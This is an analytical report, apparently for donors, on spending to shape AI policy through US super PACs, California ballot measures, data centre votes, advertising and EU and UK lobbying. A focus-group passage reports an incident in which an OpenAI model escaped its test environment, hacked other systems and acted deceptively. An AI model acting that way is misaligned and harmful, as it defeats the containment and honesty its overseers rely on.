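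The advertisements probably didn't decide the bill's fate. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders also resented Trahan for bypassing them. The advertisements didn't make her give up on preemption either. In October she and Obernolte were still promoting a bill that included it, by then called the FRONTIER Act. The advertisements may have made it harder for other Democrats to join her, but those Democrats already had reasons not to.

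The draft also shows that money spent in a state capital can affect federal policy, even if Congress later overrides the state law. Its transparency rules resembled those that California and New York had already passed, and companies had a reason to accept them because they wanted relief from further state laws. Donors lose most if Congress overrides state laws without replacing them.

### Meta's state super PACs

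Meta responded to the state laws by setting aside $65 million in 2026 to elect state officials friendly to AI, a figure that *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* takes from The New York Times. That is more than two and a half times what Meta would spend on federal lobbying in a year at its current rate.

The United States has about 7,400 state legislators, so Meta's $65 million comes to nearly $9,000 for each. Meta can concentrate the money on far fewer of them, in the states most likely to regulate AI. Many state candidates run on small budgets, so a super PAC that would be one of several in a congressional race may be the largest spender in a state race.

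Even if Meta's spending changes few election results, it may still get legislators to listen to the company. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that politicians make time for people who have given to campaigns, including campaigns other than their own. A legislator who has seen Meta spend heavily in a neighbouring district may also hesitate to sponsor an AI bill. If pro-safety donors worked only in Washington, state legislators would hear mostly from the industry.

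### Where preemption stands

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI, but an order can't repeal state laws. Only Congress can pass a general preemption law, and by early October 2026 it hadn't. Hashim and Irwin expected none of the competing AI bills to pass before the end of the year.

Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a bill in the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress. One possibility was a bill that Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were reportedly negotiating, though they seemed far from agreement. The other was the FRONTIER Act, partly supported by Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for it.

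Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. Many Democrats had already called the FRONTIER Act unacceptable because of its preemption clause, so a bill with that clause is now less likely to pass. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed "constant oversight" of the most advanced models by the government and independent experts. Her plan doesn't mention preemption. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs also dislike the FRONTIER Act because of its preemption clause. They want an emergency switch to shut models down and a federal agency to set standards.

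These Democrats will still need some Republican votes in the Senate and, unless they can override a veto, Trump's signature. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation quoted by Hashim and Irwin, says there will be no compromise unless Cantwell is willing to discuss preemption. Safety groups that want a federal law in 2027 may therefore have to decide which state powers they would give up for it.

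## Ballot measures as a way to make AI policy

The California and New York legislatures each passed their state's first major AI safety bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed California's and Governor Hochul weakened New York's. In some states, donors can bypass the legislature and the governor by paying for an initiative, a proposed law that citizens put on the ballot by collecting signatures. If a majority votes for it, it becomes law, and the governor can't veto it.

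### How voters pass a law

In California, supporters send the text of their proposal to the attorney general, who writes the title and summary that appear on the petition. They then have 180 days to collect signatures from registered voters. An ordinary law needs signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, or 546,651 for the 2026 ballot. A constitutional amendment needs 8%, or about 875,000.

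A small mistake in the petition process can keep a measure from reaching voters, so the law firm Covington (2026) advises both sides to watch that process closely. In Marana, Arizona, opponents of a data centre submitted about 2,800 signatures, but the town clerk rejected them all because the petitions lacked a legal description of the land, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

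According to MultiState, a government affairs firm, 23 states allow citizens to initiate measures. They are all the western states except Hawaii and New Mexico, plus Arkansas, Florida, Illinois, Maine, Massachusetts, Michigan, Missouri, Nebraska, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma and South Dakota. Florida and Illinois allow only constitutional amendments, and Illinois limits those to the structure of its legislature. New York, Texas and Virginia have no statewide initiative. Only Congress can pass federal laws, so an initiative has the same limits as any other state law on AI.

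States differ in how well they protect initiatives from their legislatures. In Maine and Idaho, legislators can amend or repeal an initiative by an ordinary majority. California's legislature needs voters' approval for any change, unless the initiative allows changes without it. Strong protection would prevent companies from getting an AI safety law repealed the following year by lobbying legislators, but it could also preserve a technical definition long after the definition had stopped covering the most dangerous models.

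Donors can give unlimited amounts to ballot measure committees, because the Supreme Court struck down limits on these contributions in 1981. State law requires the committees to report their donors. Charities can also spend their whole lobbying allowance on a ballot measure. Tax law treats appeals to voters about a measure as direct lobbying, because the voters are acting as legislators, so the tighter cap on appeals to the public doesn't apply.

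### What a California campaign costs

OpenAI planned to give at least $10 million to get a measure on chatbots and children onto California's 2026 ballot, according to a news report republished by MEXC. That is about $18 for each signature required to put an ordinary law on the ballot, compared with an average of $9.38 for measures on the ballot in 2023 (Ballotpedia News, 2025). Campaigns also have to collect more signatures than the law requires because officials reject some. In Frederick County, Maryland, officials rejected about one in eight of the signatures on a petition for a data centre referendum.

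The election campaign usually costs more. California's campaign finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, lists the largest contributions for and against each measure. The table shows a selection from its 18 November list (FPPC, 2026).

| Initiative on the November 2026 ballot | Raised in support | Raised in opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 44, spending by health clinics | $16.9 million | $17.5 million |
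| Proposition 39, voter identification | $29.9 million | $34.0 million |
| Proposition 45, environmental review | $39.6 million | $38.6 million |
| Proposition 38, bonds for immunology research | $81.4 million | No committee above $1 million |
| Proposition 40, one-time tax on billionaires | $32.4 million | $169.8 million |
| Proposition 42, ban on new personal property taxes | $159.4 million | $33.4 million |

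Some of these sums overlap, because one committee may work on several measures or pass money to another. The median amount raised in support of the nine initiatives on the ballot was about $40 million, as much as Anthropic has given Public First Action in total. One person can supply most of the money behind a measure. For example, Gary Michelson, a retired surgeon and inventor, gave $55 million directly to committees supporting Proposition 38.

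The fight over Proposition 40, a proposed California tax, shows how strongly rich people can oppose a measure that would cost them money. Its opponents raised five times as much as its supporters, and they also promoted Propositions 41 and 42. IVN's *Guide to California's Proposals for Independent-Minded Voters* explains that if either of those got more votes than the tax, the tax would fail even with a majority. One committee, whose main donors included Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor John Doerr, put about $377 million into the three campaigns. AI companies and their investors could afford a similar response to a strict AI safety initiative.

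### Whether spending decides the vote

The side with more money won nine of California's ten most expensive ballot contests, according to Ballotpedia News. The exception was the most expensive contest, in 2022, when voters rejected two rival proposals to legalise sports betting after the campaigns had raised $463.3 million. As with spending on candidates, this record doesn't show how many votes the money gained.

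For years, most political scientists thought that money could defeat a measure but did little to pass one. Elisabeth Gerber's *The Populist Paradox* (1999), for example, found that business groups were much better at blocking initiatives than at passing their own. A common explanation was that voters unsure about a complicated law vote no, so opponents only have to raise doubts.

Thomas Stratmann challenged this in *Is Spending More Potent For or Against a Proposition?* (2006). He compared places in California that had seen different amounts of television advertising about the same measures. He found that advertising won votes for both sides, and that supporters' advertising worked at least as well as opponents'.

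*Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), by John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser, found that spending in favour of a California initiative substantially raised its chance of passing, and spending against it substantially lowered that chance. The paper studied measures from 1976 to 2004 and used statistical methods to isolate differences in spending that had nothing to do with a measure's chances. Early polls on some of the measures also supported this finding. De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser explained why earlier researchers had reached a different answer. Supporters of a popular measure can save their money, while supporters of one in trouble spend heavily and often lose anyway, so a simple comparison makes supporters' spending look useless.

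The two newer studies support paying for initiatives more strongly than the older work did, and they fit Kalla and Broockman's view that voters are easier to persuade on ballot measures than in general elections. They also mean that much of each side's spending cancels out the other's. A popular AI safety measure backed by $40 million could still lose if companies spent $150 million telling voters that it would raise prices or drive jobs out of the state.

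### The chatbot initiatives of 2026

The main California initiatives on AI for 2026 concerned children's use of chatbots. They began after Governor Newsom vetoed a bill in October 2025 that was meant to keep unsafe companion chatbots away from minors. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had sponsored the bill. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar campaign by technology companies.

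On 22 October, Common Sense Media filed an initiative that went further than chatbots. According to Ballotpedia News, it would have:

- banned minors from using certain chatbots;
- banned the sale of minors' data without their consent;
- set damages for children harmed by chatbots or social media;
- banned smartphones during the school day.

OpenAI filed its own initiative on 5 December. It would have required chatbots to tell users under 18 that they were talking to an AI, and developers to adopt safety protocols. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's version mostly repeated existing law. Each initiative contained a clause under which the one with more votes would prevail if voters approved both, so OpenAI's could have cancelled the stricter one.

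The two sides merged their proposals on 9 January 2026. The merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, would have required companies to estimate users' ages, banned advertising aimed at children, and prevented chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with them, according to Common Sense Media (2026). It dropped the school phone ban. It also left out families' right to sue and relied on the attorney general for enforcement, as Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports. FPPC's *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot* lists OpenAI as the only large donor to the supporting committee, with $10 million.

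Other children's advocates disliked the deal. The measure allowed the legislature to amend it only by a two-thirds vote and only in ways consistent with its purpose. One critic told LAist that this would make it very hard to respond to new dangers as the technology changed. On 12 February, Encode and the children's group Fairplay welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead, and said they would also oppose a bill with the same contents (Fairplay 2026). They and others still weren't sure that OpenAI had abandoned the initiative. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition letter asking OpenAI to withdraw it fully. The California Secretary of State's *2026 ballot measure contribution totals* list no AI initiative for November.

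Seven months after the retreat, Newsom signed SB 1119, which limits how long minors can spend with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. OpenAI supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026).

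### Filing a measure to get a law

A campaign can succeed without reaching the ballot. California lets supporters withdraw an initiative until it officially qualifies, about four months before the election. Until then, they can offer to drop the measure if the legislature passes an acceptable bill. Companies have a reason to accept the bill because it saves them from paying for a campaign against the measure, and legislators get a law they can amend later. California's 2018 privacy law came from such a deal with a property developer who had funded an initiative.

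The leaders of OpenAI and Common Sense Media said in January that they might withdraw their merged ballot measure if legislators acted quickly, according to the report on MEXC. OpenAI then dropped the initiative and later supported a bill on the same subject, though it had lobbied against one the year before.

It is hard to say how much of that change the initiatives caused. The legislature had already passed a chatbot bill in 2025, so it needed little pressure to act. By March, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, which gave the company and the governor other reasons to accept a law. The initiatives' most plausible effect was on OpenAI. Common Sense Media's filing threatened the company with stricter rules than a bill would impose and left it little time to respond. OpenAI filed a rival measure within seven weeks.

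The same tactic works for industry. OpenAI filed its own measure, which gave it leverage to bargain Common Sense Media out of the right to sue. Uber gave $78.8 million to a 2026 measure on lawyers in car accident cases, while trial lawyers raised $43.7 million to fight it and to promote measures aimed at ride-hailing companies. None of these measures reached the ballot. The two sides may have agreed to a truce, but the FPPC records only that such measures were "withdrawn or failed to qualify".

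Filing a ballot measure puts little pressure on legislators unless they believe that its supporters can pay for the signatures and the campaign, and that it would probably pass. This favours donors with a great deal of money ready to spend, and the tactic could be cheap for them if they never have to run the campaign. Donors also need to know which compromise they would accept, or they may end up paying for an election they had hoped to avoid.

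Opponents of data centres have used similar pressure with almost no money. In Mason, Michigan, residents who thought the city's data centre rules were too weak submitted 700 signatures for a referendum to overturn them. The council repealed the rules itself, by four votes to two, but the petition did not secure stronger ones. The mayor pointed out that the council could re-enact the old rules at its next meeting, while waiting for the vote would have suspended them for five months.

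### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 went against the industry (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). Voters approved 27 measures to limit or criticise data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped or supported them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain developments, including data centres.

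Only five of the approved measures were complete bans. Another 12 were partial bans, some of which applied only to large sites. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding, and four came from Wilmington, Ohio, where residents had forced a vote on land for a proposed $6 billion data centre. Roughly 80% voted against rezoning each of the four plots, according to The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026).

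Little of this required large donors. Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development needed 1,122 valid signatures to force its referendum and handed in 1,529. *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America's first anti-data center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes a similar group in Port Washington, a city of about 12,000. In April the group won a vote, 2,710 to 1,371, to require voter approval for large tax incentives. Most of the organisers Ballotpedia names are residents' groups like these. Neither Ballotpedia's list nor Bonatesta's analysis reports what the campaigns spent or attributes any of the money to AI safety donors.

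Statewide measures are harder to get on the ballot. The group that wanted to ban large data centres throughout Ohio needed 413,487 valid signatures. All the measures voters decided in November were local.

The results tell us little about whether voters support rules on the most advanced AI models, because they were voting on land use in their own towns. They worried about electricity, water, noise and the size of the sites (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Texas, tax breaks added to the anger. An organiser in El Paso said rural voters saw the people closing their schools give billions to data centres (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). A voter could hold all these objections and have no opinion on whether outside auditors should test an AI model, or could want strict audits and still welcome a data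 centre for the jobs.

The places that voted weren't typical either, since many held a vote because residents already opposed a project. That doesn't fully explain the results, because 71% of Ohioans in an October poll cited by Trapnell favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. But the poll, like the votes, was about construction rather than frontier safety. Gage treats the data centre votes as a success for populists of the left and right, whom she distinguishes from the AI safety camp. Donors who want to know whether voters would pass a frontier safety law would learn more from a poll that showed people the law's text and the arguments AI companies would run in ads against it.

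## Paid advertising and public persuasion about AI risk

Polls about advanced AI itself, rather than data centres, also find large majorities for strict rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, with Republicans only five points less likely than Democrats to want one. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it.

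People tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, so these figures probably overstate support. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, who preferred regulation even when the question included the risk that America might lose its lead in AI.

Advertising about AI risk can aim to change what people think, make them care more about what they already think, or show politicians that voters care. If 86% of voters already want an off switch, a campaign to change minds could add at most 14 points. The other two aims leave much more room for progress.

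In June 2025, people still ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, according to a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the US (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Political scientists call an issue's place in such a ranking its salience. When salience is low, officials and interest groups mostly decide policy, and legislators risk few votes by ignoring majority opinion.

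Politicians also have to guess how much voters care, partly from the calls and letters they get. An advertisement that asks viewers to phone their representative, like Public First Action's about Josh Gottheimer, can therefore be useful even if it changes nobody's mind.

### How much advertisements change opinions, and for how long

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 34,000 people, using 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, the researchers showed one or two political advertisements to a random part of a national sample and a car insurance advertisement to the rest. Everyone then rated the candidates on a five-point scale.

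The average advertisement moved ratings by 0.05 points in the intended direction. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ads, and ads from outside groups worked about as well as those from campaigns. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded alike. The largest positive effect in any week was 0.43 points, according to the study's *Errata*, which corrects figures without changing the conclusions.

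These people gave their ratings straight after watching. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, measured how quickly the effect fades. Early in Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign for governor of Texas, they randomized when about $2 million of advertising would start in different media markets and how much television advertising each market would get. Interviewers phoned voters every day.

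Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher on average in the weeks when the television advertisements ran, according to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, so it seems not to have lasted. J-PAL estimates that the heaviest advertising cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter it won over. That is cheap, but a year of it in Texas alone would cost about $156 million at 2006 prices. Advertising is therefore better suited to a vote with a known date than to changing opinion for the long term.

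Perry was a candidate, and advertisements about policy might work differently. Kalla and Broockman's *“Outside Lobbying” over the Airwaves* (2021) randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of interest groups' television advertisements about either immigration or discrimination against transgender people. It surveyed some voters while the advertisements ran and others one or three days after they stopped. Three of the four advertisements barely affected opinions, and the effect of the fourth disappeared within a day, though voters did remember a fact from one of them. Many Americans already had firm views on both subjects, so there may be more room for persuasion on a less familiar subject such as AI.

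Hewitt and colleagues analysed advertisement tests from Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns, which show how much the choice of advertisement matters. The table shows how much the advertisements changed people's choice of candidate straight after viewing. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects outside a survey.

| Races | Average effect | Standard deviation across advertisements |
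|---|---|---|
| Below president, 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Below president, 2020 | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| President, 2020 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

In 2018, an advertisement one standard deviation above the average was nearly five times as persuasive as one a standard deviation below the average. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, the best strategy was to spend more than 10% of the media budget on tests. Features that predicted success in 2018 didn't predict it in 2020, so an AI message that tests well now will need testing again before the 2028 elections.

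### Which arguments about AI risk move people

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would be most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity, did worst.

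Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they have never experienced. They want campaigners to talk about everyday harms and use the resulting public pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk.

The test doesn't show that this would work, because it compares messages only with one another and nobody had to sign anything. Even the lowest-ranked message might persuade people. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw that worry as a reason for political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Legislators may also respond to pressure about jobs or children with laws on those issues, as California did with its new chatbot law.

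Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August of that year, in which liberals and conservatives reacted to scripts about AI. The first script cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

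The second script replaced the warnings with a description of the Hugging Face breach, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had seemed speculative in the first round now seemed plausible. Engagious recommends starting with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the breach, then future catastrophes, and finally specific rules. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation".

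Engagious calls the effect of the breach sizable but doesn't put a number on it. The breach may not explain the whole improvement, because the second script also included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising.

Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" and tests by the Department of Energy, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for safeguards without convincing people that AI could kill everyone, but they may still need to convince them of this to make them care enough to act.

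A longer and more direct argument about extinction can also change people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attendees estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

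The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. The average estimate among the ten self-described experts fell by four points, though only two of them changed their answers. Before the event, 93% of the audience already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, so the event could do more to strengthen opinions than to change them. Afterward, 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed had risen from 73% to 85%.

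This audience had chosen to spend an hour on the subject, Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and there was no comparison group. The result is therefore weak evidence of how strangers would respond to a 30-second advertisement. Kestin and Soares also conducted their second survey at the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

### Campaigns for and against AI safeguards

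ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI, has worked with SciShow and other online creators to explain the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It has also worked with *TIME* and *The Guardian*, and has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in the US, Britain, Canada and Germany. Creators have an advantage over advertisers because their viewers already trust them and may watch for much longer than a 30-second ad. But counting partners and briefings doesn't measure how many viewers changed their minds or contacted a legislator.

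On the other side, Leading the Future runs an advocacy group called Build American AI, which launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *Wired* report that a marketing agency offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's message by presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. At that price, $10 million would pay for 2,000 videos.

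Polls and focus groups suggest that the industry's message is hard to sell. Voters in Change Research's survey still wanted rules after weighing the risk of falling behind China. Participants in Engagious's focus groups disbelieved many of the promises in an optimistic script about health, food and the economy. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested Marc Andreessen's statement that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created and that developing it is a moral obligation. Only 32% of voters agreed and 31% disagreed, so many have yet to take a side.

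Concern about China can also help pro-safety groups. Conservatives in the focus groups worried more than liberals that China would get advanced chips and use them against the US. Some conservative men feared that American rules would not constrain China, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

Public First's early advertisements used similar themes. In February 2026 its Republican super PAC praised Senator Pete Ricketts, who wants to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Public First Action's first advertisement supported two bills by Marsha Blackburn, one on children's online safety and one to write President Trump's call for a national AI framework into law. These choices fit the results of the later focus groups and the finding that messages about children do well.

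### What super PAC advertisements talk about

Many of the super PACs' advertisements don't mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), written for the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic super PAC praised Ben McAdams in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Its Republican super PAC called Chris Gober of Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also used opposite messages about Trump in Texas, where they backed the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred.

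By April, AI groups were already running advertisements that didn't mention the technology, including the one for Gober, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported. In the New York primary, Public First's Democratic super PAC responded to attacks on Alex Bores over Palantir's immigration work by claiming that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat, according to NBC News. Neither message explained what Bores's AI law would do.

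A super PAC has good reasons to talk about whatever wins votes, but an advertisement about Trump can't make voters care more about AI. If the candidate wins, other politicians learn that an AI group is willing to spend money, but not whether voters want AI safeguards.

Campaigning on subjects other than AI hurts the pro-safety side more than the industry. Groups that want light regulation can do well when voters are thinking about something else, because lobbyists then have more influence. Pro-safety groups have public opinion on their side, but that helps them only if politicians expect people to vote based on AI. These groups' decision to campaign on other subjects suggests they doubted that AI would win many votes, at least in those races.

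### Why the rise in concern can't simply be credited to advertising

Concern about AI was growing before either network existed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reviewed earlier surveys and found that most of the public favoured regulation, and that concern had risen in the few surveys that repeated the same questions. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters in July 2023, cited by Kestin and Soares, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

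News about people harmed by AI seems to have drawn more attention than organised warnings. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and leading researchers and company heads signed a statement on extinction from the Center for AI Safety. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they rose as the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

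In 2026 the advertising coincided with the Hugging Face breach, lawsuits over chatbots and dozens of local fights about data centres. Comparing polls from before and after the campaigns would attribute the effects of all these events to the advertising. It also would not show whether the industry's advertisements had prevented some public concern.

Advertising may still have helped spread the news. Most of Engagious's participants hadn't heard of the Hugging Face breach until someone told them, and Kalla and Broockman found that voters can remember a fact from an advertisement even when it doesn't change their opinions. Telling people about a real incident may therefore be a better use of airtime than telling them what to think about it.

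Donors could test this by copying the Texas experiment. They could run advertisements about an incident in randomly chosen media markets and not in others. During the campaign and a month later, they could ask people in both groups what they think the country's most important problems are and whether they have contacted a legislator about AI. They could also ask congressional offices how many calls came from each market.

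## Spending in Brussels, London and other capitals outside the United States

British law would have prevented most of the advertising that AI groups bought in the 2026 midterms. An outside group can spend at most about £762,000, or $1 million, to influence a UK general election, and that limit covers the whole year before the vote. The Public First network spent about 13 times as much on a single House primary. Much of Europe restricts election money too, so donors who spend abroad mostly have to pay for lobbying, which has no such limits. Their money achieves more there than in the United States only if a few well-informed people can change rules that bind the American companies building the most advanced models.

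### How outsiders can influence EU law

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies to companies that sell AI in the EU, including American ones. The European Commission drafted it, and committees of the European Parliament and the governments of the member states amended it before all three agreed on a text. Many of its requirements are general, so lobbying continued after it passed. European standards bodies write the technical standards that companies can follow to comply. Independent experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on these models. At each stage, officials need people who can explain how to test a model, and even a small group can afford to employ one or two.

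Lobbyists have to join the EU's Transparency Register before they can meet commissioners or get a pass to the Parliament. Companies declare roughly what they spend on lobbying, how many people do it and which legislation they track. Non-commercial groups declare their total budget and main sources of funding. According to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), they have not had to declare a lobbying budget since September 2021. Nobody can therefore calculate a reliable total for what civil society spends on lobbying.

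The companies' figures have problems too. The register is based on an agreement between the EU institutions rather than a law. LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns against corporate influence, complains in *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) that the register has too few staff to check what lobbyists declare. The group suspects some companies of declaring too little, and found at least 16 entries that looked implausibly high.

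A 2024 EU regulation on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, covers paid messages about legislation as well as elections. Each message must name its sponsor on a label. In the three months before an election or referendum, publishers may not sell advertising about that vote to sponsors from outside the EU, or to European organisations that foreigners control. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU rather than comply, so an online campaign about the AI Act would be hard to run even when it is legal. National laws also restrict gifts to parties. France, for example, bans company donations and limits an individual's to €7,500 a year.

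### Industry and civil society in Brussels

The technology industry spends heavily on lobbying in Europe, even though elections there may be cheap. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* that the sector spends about €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, based on research by the campaign groups LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory. The figure was €113 million in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. A narrower count by LobbyControl in May 2026 found that the 23 biggest spenders declared €73 million, which is roughly what 11 technology companies and their trade associations spend in Washington in a year, according to Issue One's figures.

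AI safety groups spend very little by comparison. The Future of Life Institute reported spending €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including salaries and a consultancy (register entry, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend*). Meta declares more than 20 times as much. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, had the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists in 2024 and had held seven high-level meetings with the Commission.

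These small teams have had some success. According to a Politico report summarised by NEWS.am, the Future of Life Institute influenced some of the most disputed parts of the AI Act and won arguments against Google and Microsoft. The institute wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI, which the Commission's 2021 draft had largely ignored. The final Act did cover it, though the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would have made such models hard to leave out anyway. The same report called the institute a lobbying group backed by Elon Musk and linked to an ideology popular among technology billionaires, but most of the people Politico spoke to thought it had been effective, and one described its staff as pragmatic.

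### The proposal to delay the AI Act

The industry had more success after the Act became law. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister advising the Commission, named the AI Act and data protection as targets for deregulation. Less than two weeks later Meta organised an open letter under the name "EU needs AI", which claimed to speak for European businesses. LobbyControl found that at least a third of the letter's supporters worked for Meta, took its money or had a close partnership with it. If that is right, the letter was astroturfing, a sponsor's campaign presented as a spontaneous movement.

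The companies also enlisted the US government. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's most senior lobbyist, said the company would ask President Trump for help when it felt EU rules discriminated against it. A week later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lobbied US senators to resist European technology laws.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. It would have delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, by up to 16 months. The Commission had held five workshops on how the existing laws were working. Of the 138 attendees, 114 represented companies and nine came from civil society. NGOs' share of meetings with commissioners' closest advisers had also fallen, from 22% under the previous Commission to 16%.

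Business and Human Rights Centre's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the package with the industry's demands article by article and concluded that much of it came from technology companies. A close match doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the changes. Draghi had named the AI Act before Meta's letter appeared, the Commission already wanted to make Europe more competitive, and the standards companies needed in order to comply with the high-risk rules were late.

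The proposal did not delay the duties of companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, so it matters less to donors worried about catastrophic risk than its critics' language suggests. Since August 2025 the Act has required those companies to assess and reduce severe risks. Donors could fund people to defend those duties and press the AI Office to enforce them. Advocates in Washington have done best when defending existing rules, and that approach is available in Brussels because the rules AI safety groups want to keep are already law.

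Enforcement is also where American pressure could do the most damage, and advocacy in Brussels can't remove the threat of US retaliation. In March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, postponed a €1 billion fine on Google under a different law, reportedly to avoid such retaliation.

### British limits on election spending and foreign money

UK law calls outside groups that try to influence elections "non-party campaigners". Each may spend up to £586,549 in England, £81,571 in Scotland, £54,566 in Wales and £39,444 in Northern Ireland on a general election, according to Bates Wells' *New spending limits for non-party campaigners*. Lower limits apply to a campaign that promotes only one party. Political parties spent a record £94 million on the 2024 election, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Spending limits explainer* (2026). That is about $122 million, less than twice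 the $64 million that cryptocurrency groups spent on Ohio's 2026 Senate race.

The limits cover only activities that a reasonable person would think were meant to influence how people vote, according to the UK government's *Non-party campaigner* (2023), a draft code of practice. A private briefing for a member of Parliament doesn't count, and a long-running issue campaign usually doesn't either when no election is near. But the limits apply to the 365 days before polling day, even if the prime minister calls the election with six weeks' notice, so a group that advertises about AI has to watch its wording all the time.

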